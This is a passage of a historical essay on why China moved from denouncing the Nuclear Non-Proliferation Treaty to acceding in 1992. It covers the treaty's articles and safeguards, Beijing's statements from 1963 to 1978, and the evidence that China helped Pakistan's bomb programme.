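# How China went from denouncing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to joining it in 1992

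## What the treaty asks and where it placed China

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), and every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) counts 191 parties. That figure includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, though governments still dispute whether the withdrawal was lawful. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

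China stayed out of the treaty for more than twenty years before joining on 9 March 1992. In the 1970s it attacked the treaty as a superpower conspiracy, as the state broadcaster CGTN recalls in *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*. While outside, it also helped Pakistan build a bomb. In *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the treaty the "cornerstone" of the international non-proliferation regime. Any explanation of this reversal has to start with what membership required, which was far less for China than for almost any other state.

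The treaty grew out of a fear that many more countries would soon get the bomb. In March 1963 the US president, John F. Kennedy, warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed nations. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, a secret Department of Defense memorandum from February 1963 had named eight countries that would probably be able to make nuclear weapons within ten years, including China, India, Israel, Japan and Sweden. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, before either superpower had submitted a draft treaty. The United States submitted one in August 1965 and the Soviet Union a month later. In August 1967 the two governments introduced identical texts, and on 12 June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the final version by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

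The People's Republic had no vote that day because the government in Taiwan still held China's UN seat. Taiwan signed the NPT the day it opened for signature and ratified it on 27 January 1970, according to the list of parties in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026).

### The bargain, article by article

The treaty has a preamble and eleven articles. Some articles bind every member, while others bind only the nuclear-weapon states or only the other members. The full text is in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

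Article I prohibits the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". They also may not "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. This covers help of any sort, including supplying a bomb design or weapon-grade uranium. It also covers help to states that have not joined the treaty, such as Pakistan, so China would breach the treaty if it helped Pakistan towards a bomb after becoming a party. Before China joined, the NPT placed no obligation on it.

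In Article II, all other parties make a matching promise not to receive nuclear weapons, make or otherwise acquire them, or seek or accept help in making them.

The first paragraph of Article III obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The second paragraph restricts exports. No party, including the nuclear-weapon states, may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with "source" material (chiefly natural uranium) or "special fissionable" material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) for peaceful purposes unless that material comes under safeguards. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissionable material. Because China sold nuclear goods abroad, the second paragraph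 had direct commercial consequences for it.

Under Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, provided that they keep to Articles I and II. Parties able to help others with civilian technology undertake to do so, with particular regard for developing regions.

Article VI commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or limit on warheads, and it does not require the negotiations to reach a result. The NPT thus prohibits the spread of weapons to new states, which specialists call horizontal proliferation, but requires only negotiations on the growth of existing arsenals, which they call vertical proliferation.

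Many members have resented that imbalance from the start. The United Nations (1992) noted in its disarmament yearbook that critics had objected to the two categories of membership since the treaty began to operate, and that Article VI had caused the most difficulty at the first four review conferences. The dispute continues. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus, and BASIC, a British think tank, reads this as a sign that members increasingly treat the treaty's obligations as separate rather than as parts of one bargain. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired that February with no replacement.

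### What safeguards cover

Much of the later argument about China's exports is about which facilities inspectors could enter. The IAEA, founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, can inspect a state's facilities only under a safeguards agreement with that state, and the agreement determines what inspectors may see. The agency's statute does not require states to accept safeguards in order to join (IAEA 2021), so China did not open any plant to inspection merely by joining in 1984.

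Under a comprehensive agreement, which diplomats also call full-scope safeguards, the agency checks all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities, wherever it is. Non-nuclear-weapon members of the NPT must accept such an agreement. By May 2023 the agency had concluded them with 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*.

India, Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the treaty, have item-specific agreements, which cover only the material, facilities and equipment they name. If a foreign company sold Pakistan a power reactor under such an agreement, inspectors could count the fuel going into and out of that reactor. They would have no right to enter an enrichment plant elsewhere in the country that the agreement didn't name, even if the plant was making uranium for bombs. Full-scope safeguards would legally cover any such plant. *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*,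 in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that Pakistan's Chashma site has four operating reactors supplied by China. Pakistan's safeguards are still item-specific.

Read literally, the exporter's rule in Article III requires safeguards only on the nuclear material involved in the sale, not full-scope safeguards in the buyer's country. This is open to some argument because the rule refers to "the safeguards required by this Article", and the paragraph before it requires safeguards on everything. But that requirement applies to members of the treaty, and Pakistan is not one. On the literal reading, a member could sell Pakistan a safeguarded reactor while Pakistan's weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors.

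The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary-offer agreements with the IAEA. Each state lists the facilities it is willing to open to inspection, and the IAEA can choose only from that list. The agreement also sets out when the state may withdraw material from safeguards. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China signed its agreement in September 1988, and it came into force a year later. China therefore had safeguards at home about two and a half years before it joined the NPT, which does not require them of nuclear-weapon states.

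Even full-scope safeguards can miss a secret weapons programme. Iraq was a party to the NPT, but the agency's inspections failed to detect its programme, which came to light only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

### The 1967 line, for China and for Pakistan

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The size of a state's arsenal and its record on helping others do not affect its status.

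China had tested its first bomb in October 1964, about 26 months before the treaty's cutoff, so it could join and keep its arsenal. Article II did not apply to it, and neither did the duty to accept inspections. It could go on building warheads and making fissile material for them, subject only to the promise to negotiate. It could also go on testing, since the aim of ending all nuclear tests appears in the preamble but no article prohibits them. Joining did require China to refrain from helping other countries get the bomb and to insist on safeguards for its nuclear exports.

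Membership also gave China the power to block amendments to the treaty, a power few states have. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and takes effect only after all five have ratified it.

Pakistan had not exploded a nuclear device by 1967, so the treaty permanently classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, whatever it builds or tests afterwards. To join, it would have to promise under Article II not to make nuclear weapons and open all of its peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors, which in practice means giving up the bomb. South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear devices, dismantled them before acceding on 10 July 1991, and its government admitted to them two years later. Pakistan could join and keep its weapons only if the members amended the definition, and each of the five nuclear-weapon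 states could veto that.

India is in the same position. It set off its first nuclear explosion in May 1974, more than seven years after the treaty's cutoff. India called the explosion a peaceful scientific test, but this does not change its status, because the treaty's definition covers any "nuclear explosive device" as well as weapons.

Governments that had not tested a nuclear device before the treaty's cutoff date understandably call the date arbitrary. Its defenders usually argue that the states already armed would not have signed a treaty requiring immediate disarmament, and that a movable date would have let any other state gain the same status by testing a device. A fixed date avoids both problems but creates an inequality that no later conduct can change. China was unusual in denouncing this inequality while being on the favoured side of it.

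### What the text leaves out

The NPT has no article on violations, sets no penalty for them, and creates no body to hear complaints. By contrast, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators finished in the year China joined the NPT, has an article on redressing violations and allows measures that include sanctions.

Enforcement of the NPT has to come from outside the treaty. In an overview, the IAEA describes its safeguards partly as an early-warning mechanism and a trigger for responses by others. The obvious body to respond is the UN Security Council. On 31 January 1992, five weeks before China's accession, the Council's members declared at a summit that they would take "appropriate measures" over any violations the IAEA reported to them. This was a political statement outside the treaty, and each of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto Council action.

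The treaty also has no system for checking compliance with Article I, a gap that matters more for China than for most members. Article III safeguards cover only the promises of the non-nuclear-weapon states. If a nuclear-weapon state secretly handed over a bomb design, other governments would have to find out through their own intelligence services and respond by their own means. China's Article I promise was legally binding from the first day, but its practical force depended on whether other governments detected a breach and what they were prepared to do about it.

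The treaty restricts exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use but does not list the items. A group of exporting countries, the Zangger Committee, drew up a "trigger list" of items whose sale should require safeguards, and the IAEA published it in September 1974. A second body, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed on export guidelines that its members sent to the IAEA in January 1978. Both arrangements are voluntary, and joining the NPT does not bring a country into either. China was not one of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 27 members at the end of 1992.

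The treaty was particularly weak on ordinary industrial goods. Article III does not cover a machine tool or special alloy that was not designed for nuclear work, even if it could be useful in a bomb programme. The suppliers' group acted to close this gap at a meeting in Warsaw that began on 31 March 1992, three weeks after China's accession. It agreed controls on dual-use items in 65 categories, but these did not bind China.

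Article X also lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

### Joining late

States could sign the NPT only until it entered into force in March 1970. A state that had not signed by then can still join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as signing and ratifying. It deposits a document with the depositary governments (Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, since succeeded by Russia), and the treaty binds it from that day. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, lists 9 March 1992 as the date China acceded and the treaty entered into force for it. The database shows no Chinese reservation, so China accepted the articles as they stood, including those it had attacked for years.

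France had also refused to sign in 1968, but it had announced then that it would behave exactly as the members did. It acceded on 3 August 1992. By the end of that year the treaty had 155 parties, including, for the first time, all five nuclear-weapon states. The newcomers had joined in time to help decide how long the treaty should last. Article X left that decision to a majority of the parties at a conference 25 years after entry into force, in 1995.

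### Chronology, 1963 to 1992

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the date China joined the IAEA, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pact Gets OK of Lawmakers* (1991) reports the two steps of 1991.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 March 1963 | Kennedy warns of a world with 15 to 25 nuclear-armed nations |
| 16 October 1964 | China explodes its first nuclear device |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; China and France do not sign |
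| 5 March 1970 | The NPT enters into force with 46 parties |
| 18 May 1974 | India carries out its first nuclear explosion |
| 1984 | China joins the IAEA |
| September 1988 | China signs a voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
| August 1991 | Premier Li Peng says that China agrees in principle to join the NPT |
| 29 December 1991 | Chinese legislators vote to join |
| 9 March 1992 | China accedes to the NPT |
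| 3 August 1992 | France accedes, the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to join |

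## Why Beijing denounced the treaty, 1963 to 1978

China could have joined the NPT in 1968 and kept its weapons, but Beijing denounced the treaty. Chinese leaders had already used most of the same arguments in 1963 against a ban on nuclear tests, when China had no bomb and they suspected Washington and Moscow of trying to stop it from getting one.

### Suspicions of a deal

In 1961 Premier Zhou Enlai remarked that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. China was then trying to build its own, and the Soviet Union, its main helper, had recently stopped helping. According to Beijing, the Soviet Union agreed on 15 October 1957 to supply a sample bomb and the technical data for making one, then broke the agreement on 20 June 1959. Thomas Hughes, who ran the US State Department's intelligence bureau, observed in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition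 Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (1963) that Moscow complained when China made this public but did not deny it.

China had reason to suspect a US-Soviet deal at its expense. In August 1962 Moscow told Beijing privately that it was talking with Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, about an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. *Soviet Tactics in Talks on Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons* (Roger Hilsman, 1962), an American memorandum written early the next month, confirms that such talks were under way and analyses wording that Moscow had put forward on 23 August. China protested in three memoranda between September 1962 and June 1963. By its own later account, it told Moscow that it would not tolerate a US-Soviet treaty that took away the Chinese people's right to resist American nuclear threats.

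Washington denied the charge of collusion. *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*, a newspaper report of August 1963, quoted an American spokesman as saying that the United States opposed the spread of nuclear weapons but had no specific agreement with Moscow on the matter. This was true but incomplete. A month later Hughes told his government that the Soviet position on the spread of weapons had "an anti-Peiping slant" (Peiping was the usual American name for Beijing). He also reported that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had agreed with a Western visitor who hoped for broader arms control before China became a nuclear power. Beijing's charge of a "conspiracy" was therefore exaggerated, but it had some basis.

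### The attack on the test ban

On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allows them underground. Six days later the Chinese government called it "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" in a statement quoted by Taiwan Today. A later summary by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, omits this phrase and keeps only the programme Beijing proposed instead of the treaty.

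Zhou sent that programme to the world's heads of government on 2 August, and Peking Review (1963), China's English-language weekly, printed his letter. All countries would destroy their nuclear weapons and the means of delivering them, and close the laboratories and factories behind them. Four measures would come first:

- an end to all military bases on foreign soil
- nuclear-free zones in Asia and the Pacific, Central Europe, Africa and Latin America
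- no export or import of nuclear weapons or of technical data for making them
- an end to all tests, including those underground

The ban on exports and imports was close to what NPT members would promise each other five years later. Beijing was thus willing to endorse a ban on transfers if it came with large concessions from the superpowers, but objected to a ban without them.

The offer may not have been serious. The Asian and Pacific zone was to include the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither could have accepted it and stayed a nuclear power, so China ran little risk in proposing it. In *A Reply to Peking* (1963), the Soviet government said that China had copied the programme from Soviet proposals that China had recently dismissed as illusions. It also said that Mao Zedong had signed a manifesto in 1957 calling for an end to tests as a first step. Both are debating points from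 a hostile government, but the 1957 signature casts doubt on the claim that China's position had never changed.

On 5 September 1963 Zhou explained his objections in a talk with Kenyan nationalists, published by the Wilson Center as *Zhou Enlai's Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963). He said the nuclear powers had stopped testing in the atmosphere because they already had the data they needed, and that they could still test underground, produce and stockpile weapons, pass them to allies and use them. The United States had already tested underground three times since signing on 5 August. Countries without the bomb had restricted themselves and would still face what he called nuclear blackmail.

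Zhou correctly listed what the test ban did not restrict, but he overstated what it prohibited. He told the Kenyans that countries which signed would have no right to possess nuclear weapons, but the treaty restricts only where a country may test. India signed it and carried out its 1974 explosion underground without breaking it. Zhou was also wrong to expect that every NATO member would get nuclear weapons through a planned multilateral force, which never came into being. In *Russo-American Duopoly*, an Indian commentary that also criticized the superpowers, Girilal Jain pointed out that neither had ever given its allies control of nuclear weapons, with a partial exception for Britain.

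Besides complaining of unfairness, Beijing argued in a statement of 15 August 1963 that nuclear weapons endangered peace in imperialist hands and protected it in socialist ones. So as long as the imperialists refused a ban, it reasoned, world peace would be safer the more socialist countries had the bomb.

The Soviet government replied that if more socialist countries acquired nuclear weapons, countries in the opposing bloc would follow, starting with West Germany and Japan. It had reason to expect rivals to react, but neither West Germany nor Japan built a bomb after China did. India, which had fought a border war with China in 1962, eventually built one.

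### The statements of 1964 and 1968

Within hours of its first nuclear test on 16 October 1964, China presented the bomb as a step towards abolishing all nuclear weapons. Its aim, according to *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), was "to break the nuclear monopoly of the nuclear powers and to eliminate nuclear weapons". The government argued that the nuclear powers were haughty because they had the weapon and others did not, and that once their opponents had it too, blackmail would work less well and a complete ban would become more likely. China promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and again proposed a summit of all countries, which would begin with a promise by the nuclear powers not to use their weapons against each other or anyone else.

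No such summit took place, and the forecast about disarmament was wrong. By the end of 1964, Britain, France and China had all broken the monopoly by building nuclear weapons of their own, but the Soviet arsenal kept growing into the 1980s.

China's best-known attack on the NPT came on 13 June 1968, the day after the UN General Assembly endorsed the text. Renmin Ribao (the People's Daily), the Communist Party's newspaper, ran it under the byline "Commentator". Peking Review (1968) printed a translation titled "A Nuclear Fraud Jointly Hatched by the United States and the Soviet Union". Later writers often call the piece an editorial and translate its headline with "collusion" instead of "fraud".

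The commentator made four main charges:

- The superpowers could go on making nuclear weapons and gave no promise not to use them against countries without any, while those countries lost the right to develop them in self-defence and faced restrictions even on peaceful uses. He quoted a saying about magistrates who may burn down houses while common people may not light a lamp.
- This was a "thoroughly unequal treaty". Chinese readers would have recognised the phrase as the standard name for the agreements that foreign powers had forced on China in the nineteenth century.
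- The superpowers and Britain were offering "nuclear protection" to countries that joined, and this would turn those countries into protectorates.
- The whole scheme was part of a plot to encircle China by placing India and other neighbours under a nuclear umbrella.

Much of the first charge is accurate, including the complaint that the NPT contains no promise not to use nuclear weapons. But the commentator left out the treaty's articles on disarmament talks and peaceful nuclear energy. The encirclement charge was poorly supported, since India refused to join the treaty.

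He also failed to mention that the treaty gave China the same privileges as the two governments he was attacking. His talk of a two-power monopoly was hard to reconcile with his boast, a few paragraphs later, that the monopoly "was broken long ago".

The commentator dropped one of Beijing's complaints from 1963 and 1964, that the test ban allowed Washington to arm West Germany and other allies with nuclear weapons. Article I of the NPT prohibits such transfers, although the United States continued to keep weapons under its own control on allied soil. A government whose main worry was American bombs in German hands should have counted this prohibition as a gain, but the commentator did not mention it.

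### Testing the argument

Apart from the abuse, China's argument was roughly that a treaty that kept new states from getting the bomb but left existing arsenals alone would make the armed states' advantage permanent. Those arsenals threatened everyone else, and a threatened country would want a bomb of its own. In China's view, the growth of existing arsenals (vertical proliferation) therefore drove the spread of weapons to new states (horizontal proliferation). Banning the spread would leave this cause in place, so the superpowers had to disarm first. China still held this view in 1985, when Qian Jiadong, its first disarmament ambassador, said it was one-sided to treat proliferation only as a matter of new nuclear states.

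Beijing's claim that the treaty froze the superpowers' advantage is the easiest to accept. Critics in many countries also made it, including several countries that had no bomb and no plans for one. But even if the claim was right, refusing the treaty would not necessarily have shrunk the superpowers' arsenals, and Beijing never explained how it would.

Beijing was generalising from China's own experience, which is one very good example of its claim about causes. The historian John Gittings counted seven American threats to use nuclear weapons against China in the 1950s, during the Korean War, the war in Indochina and the crises over islands in the Taiwan Strait. Mao began the bomb programme in the middle of that decade.

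The claim that superpower arsenals drive proliferation does much worse as a general law. India's programme owed a good deal to fear of China, and Pakistan's to fear of India. In both cases the pressure came from a neighbour that had recently built a bomb or was about to, so the spread of weapons to new states was causing further spread. The Chinese theory did not account for China's own part in this. American and Soviet (later Russian) stockpiles fell by more than half between 1986 and 2006, while India and Pakistan tested weapons and North Korea got the bomb. Thousands of warheads remained, and North Korea feared American ones in particular, so superpower arsenals were still a cause, but one among several.

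If large arsenals are only one cause of the spread of nuclear weapons, the demand that the superpowers disarm first is harder to defend. A ban on that spread can then do some good even while those arsenals exist, because it reassures neighbours about each other. The demand also suited Beijing, because it left China with no duties of its own until Washington and Moscow disarmed.

### How far the argument served China's own bomb

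In 1963 the Soviet government said that China's real motive for opposing the test ban was the desire for its own bomb "at any cost". The timing supports this. Signing the ban in August 1963 would have made it illegal for China to test its first device above ground, as it did fourteen months later. Chinese leaders were open about wanting the weapon. In October 1963 Foreign Minister Chen Yi responded to a Soviet taunt about Chinese poverty by telling Japanese reporters that China must have modern weapons "even if China has to go without trousers", as NZPA-Reuter reported in *Bomb for China*. He also said that a test was several years away, but China carried one out within twelve months.

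Chinese leaders may well have believed the argument as well as needing it, but their response to the test ban suggests that interest outweighed principle. Beijing claimed to speak for the countries without the bomb, yet it refused to sign the test ban that most of them wanted. According to the Soviet government, more than 90 states had signed by 21 September 1963, including the overwhelming majority of newly independent countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

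The same explanation works less well for 1968. By then China had its bomb, and joining the NPT would only have barred it from helping others build weapons, which it was not doing, and put some limits on its nuclear exports, which were few.

Politics probably explains more of China's opposition. Xin Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, attributes it to anti-hegemony, meaning that China sided with the Third World in resisting domination by the two superpowers. This explanation fits 1968 better than 1963. In 1968 China was in the middle of the Cultural Revolution and on terrible terms with both Washington and Moscow, and Taiwan was about to sign the NPT in China's name. Joining would have meant accepting a text that China's two main enemies had written together. Denouncing it did China almost no harm and pleased some friendly governments.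 Tanzania was one of four countries to vote against the treaty in the General Assembly, and six days later its president, Julius Nyerere, arrived in Beijing on a state visit.

### What China did once it had the bomb

There is little sign that Beijing started helping other socialist or anti-imperialist countries to get nuclear weapons soon after its own first test, as it should have if it had meant what it said in August 1963. In 1965 Chen Yi said that China was willing to help others with the peaceful use of atomic energy, but that asking it to help make atomic bombs was "unrealistic". Beijing had itself accused Moscow of betrayal for withholding a bomb from China in 1959.

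China reportedly turned down two governments that asked for help with nuclear weapons. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt asked in the late 1960s, and Libya asked in 1970. The accounts come from journalists and later writers, including the Egyptian editor Mohamed Heikal, who was close to Nasser. The details are therefore uncertain, but the refusals are consistent with what Chen had said in public.

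Beijing's official line reconciled its words with its conduct. According to the National Security Archive (2004), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, China said that it would not help other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, but that they had every right to develop them on their own, as China had. In practice, very few poor countries could build a bomb unaided, so most of Beijing's audience could not use the right it so loudly defended.

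Some of China's other policies worked against the spread of nuclear weapons. Analysts at the Brookings Institution suggested in 1975 that China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first might partly serve this purpose, by reassuring its neighbours and making nuclear weapons look less useful. Other governments could not verify the promise, so its effect was probably small.

In the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, Latin American countries agreed to make their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A protocol to the treaty asks the nuclear powers to respect the zone, not to help any member break its obligations, and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. China signed the protocol in August 1973 and ratified it in June 1974. In substance, China had made a binding promise not to help spread nuclear weapons in one part of the world almost eighteen years before it joined the NPT.

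The protocol is better evidence of Beijing's sincerity than most of its statements. Peking Review had printed Zhou's call for a Latin American zone in 1963, and the People's Daily commentator had complained that the NPT lacked a promise of non-use, which the protocol includes. China accepted a restriction that met its stated objection. It also gave up little by doing so, since Latin America was far away and China had no military plans there.

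China had a strong reason to want fewer nuclear states in its own region. In 1971 interviews with Gough Whitlam, then leader of the opposition in Australia, and James Reston of the New York Times, Zhou expressed concern about Japan. Chinese officials feared that Japan's growing economic and military strength would lead it to acquire nuclear weapons, perhaps with American help. A Japanese bomb would have threatened China directly and weakened its influence in East Asia. The obvious legal barrier was the NPT, which Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976. For several years, Beijing was therefore attacking a treaty that helped keep nuclear weapons out of the hands of a neighbour it feared. China did not have to join the treaty to benefit from Japan's commitment.

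### The same words in 1978

None of this changed the official language. Peking Review (1976) ran an item on the two superpowers under the heading "A Fraud to Cover Up Nuclear Arms Race". Beijing had called the test ban a fraud in 1963, and its translators had used the same word for the NPT in 1968. On 30 May 1978 the People's Daily still called the NPT a conspiracy to preserve the superpowers' nuclear monopoly.

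The headline of the 1978 article, however, was about Soviet fraud and did not mention the United States. Relations with Washington had improved greatly since 1971, when the People's Republic took over China's seat at the UN, and the two governments were months away from full diplomatic relations. Beijing was making the same charge against the treaty even though its main enemy had changed, which suggests that the language was by then mostly habit. The policy of refusing to help other countries was also under strain, because by 1977 China was assisting Pakistan with projects related to nuclear weapons.

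## Help for Pakistan's bomb, 1974 to 1989

Pakistan became the exception to China's rule against helping other countries build nuclear weapons. China almost certainly gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s, and probably enough highly enriched uranium (uranium concentrated enough for bombs) for two weapons. Neither government has admitted this. The evidence comes from American intelligence, papers that Libya surrendered in 2003, and a Pakistani scientist with a record of making misleading statements. It is much stronger for some items than for others.

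### The promises of 1974 and 1976

Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons before India's 1974 nuclear test. He made the decision after India defeated Pakistan in the war of 1971, according to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010). In August 1974, three months after India's test, US intelligence estimated that Pakistan could not have nuclear weapons before 1980, and then only with "extensive foreign assistance".

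China first responded to the Indian test with a public assurance to Pakistan. After a Pakistani visit to Beijing, Pakistan's foreign minister announced in June 1974 that China would support his country against foreign aggression, including "nuclear threat and nuclear blackmail". China almost certainly said something of the kind, since it let the announcement stand. But China committed itself to nothing specific, and this was political support of a kind any government may offer a friend.

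China may also have secretly promised to help Pakistan build a bomb. American intelligence agencies reported in *Chinese Policy and Practices Regarding Sensitive Nuclear Transfers* (1983) that China gave "verbal consent" in 1974 to help Pakistan develop a nuclear explosive, and made a "hedged and conditional commitment" in 1976 to provide weapons technology. Both phrases come from the portions that Burr (2013) published in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*. The CIA withheld much of the supporting evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how good it was.

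Bhutto's own account gives some support to the later date. After the army overthrew him in 1977, he told Pakistan's Supreme Court that the most important achievement of his public life was an agreement he had concluded in June 1976, after eleven years of negotiation. He had visited Beijing that month. He did not say what the agreement covered, only that it might be his greatest contribution to the nation's survival. It was probably not an ordinary arms deal, because China had been Pakistan's main arms supplier since 1965 and neither side hid it. But Bhutto was appealing against a death sentence when he made the claim, so he had a strong reason to exaggerate his record.

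It is also unclear who in Beijing agreed. In June 1976 Zhou Enlai was dead, Mao was close to death, and radicals in the party leadership were attacking Deng Xiaoping. The National Security Archive suggests that people in the Chinese military, which had great influence over nuclear matters, eventually decided to help, but it acknowledges that this is a guess. The confusion of 1976 cannot explain the important deliveries, however, because they came five or six years later, when Deng was in charge and China had dropped most of Mao's foreign policy.

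### What American intelligence could see

In July 1977 the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, reported that China was starting to offer fuel services and technical help for Pakistan's power reactor at Karachi. The evidence for the offer is good, but the National Security Archive overstates it by listing it as assistance to weapons-related projects. Although the reactor's fuel later became a source of plutonium, the reactor produced electricity and was under IAEA safeguards.

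According to the Wilson Center, State Department analysts in the 1960s thought China was unlikely to give Pakistan nuclear weapons aid because both countries would see the risks. In September 1979 Charles Van Doren, a senior arms control official, told a presidential advisory committee that he did not believe China was doing anything to help Pakistan's weapons programme. Washington had no hard evidence at the time, and the CIA was less sure than Van Doren. That December, in *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan’s Nuclear Weapons* (1979), it judged that the "precise nature and extent" of the cooperation was uncertain.

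By 1983 the assessments were much firmer. The January estimate raised the possibility that China had handed over a fairly comprehensive package of design information from a weapon it had already tested. In June the State Department's intelligence bureau "concluded" that China had helped Pakistan's programme to develop a nuclear weapons capability. Its analysts said that China's role had for some time been limited to operating the Karachi reactor, but they now believed that the two countries had cooperated on producing fissile material and possibly on designing a nuclear device.

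The bureau was sure that China had helped, fairly sure about fissile material, and unsure about the bomb design. Public evidence is now strongest for the design.

### The papers from Libya

In late 2003 Libya gave up its secret weapons programmes and handed over drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon, in two plastic shopping bags from an Islamabad tailor. American, British and IAEA experts examined the documents, and *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) cites officials who said the design had originated in China. Libya had bought it through the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the metallurgist who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme.

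The main papers were in English and only a few of the secondary ones contained Chinese text, though press accounts often mention Chinese-language documents. The English papers may be more revealing. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya*, they include dated, handwritten notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts, whom the note-takers named. The note-takers also made rude remarks about the rival weapons team at Pakistan's atomic energy commission, which suggests that they worked for Khan. Officials told Warrick and Slevin that the notes pointed to Chinese coaching over several years.

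This is strong evidence that China gave Pakistan a design and explained it, because a forger would have had little reason to invent lecture notes containing office gossip. But the papers remain secret, the descriptions come mostly from unnamed officials, and investigators never found the middleman who delivered the papers to Libya. Diplomats quoted in the Mail & Guardian's *Following the paper trail of a nuclear warhead* (2004) believed that Pakistan had never used this design in its own weapons and had moved on to more modern ones. China's help may therefore have mattered more as training than as a blueprint.

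Chinese leaders may have meant to arm one trusted neighbour, but they had no means of stopping Khan from selling the Chinese bomb design to someone else. The Libyan papers show that it reached Libya, which China had reportedly turned away in 1970.

### Khan's account

The case for the uranium transfer depends much more on Khan's own accounts. He sent one to his wife after coming under government pressure. Pakistan then detained him in January 2004 for selling nuclear technology abroad, and he wrote another for Pakistani intelligence. Simon Henderson, a former Financial Times journalist, obtained both accounts and passed them to the Washington Post, which published its findings in November 2009.

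Jha (2009), in *China's dirty nuke nexus with Pak revealed*, summarised the Post's article. In September 1976 Khan travelled to Beijing for Mao's funeral with two other Pakistani officials, including the foreign secretary, and worked out the details of the deal that Bhutto had reached. He briefed three senior Chinese weapons officials on centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, whose design he had stolen in the Netherlands. China then supplied:

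- drawings of a nuclear weapon
- 50 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, enough for two bombs
- 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges take in as a gas

In a letter to his wife, quoted in C3S's *China as Nuclear Proliferator*, Khan wrote that the last item consisted of 10 tons of natural uranium and 5 tons enriched to 3 per cent. His colleagues were having trouble making the compound, and he said the Chinese supply allowed his laboratory to begin producing bomb-grade uranium in 1982.

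In return, Khan wrote, Pakistani teams helped build a centrifuge plant at Hanzhong in central China. Pakistan sent 135 planeloads of machines and parts, and Chinese specialists came to his research centre for weeks at a time.

The accounts differ on when the 50 kilograms arrived and on what terms. The Post dates the delivery to 1982 and quotes Khan as saying that, at his personal request, a Chinese minister "gifted" it. *Chinese aid to Pakistan’s nuclear weapons program* (2017) says that Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, sent Khan and a general to ask for it, and that it arrived in 1981 as a loan. By this account, Pakistan kept it in storage until 1985 and then offered to return it, but China replied that Pakistan could keep it, in gratitude for the help with centrifuges.

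The loan would have made sense because Pakistan was short of fissile material, and a borrowed stock would have covered the shortage until its enrichment plant at Kahuta worked. In a June 1981 report, described in the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, State Department analysts judged that Pakistan could probably already make a workable device, but that Kahuta was unlikely to produce enough material for a test before 1983.

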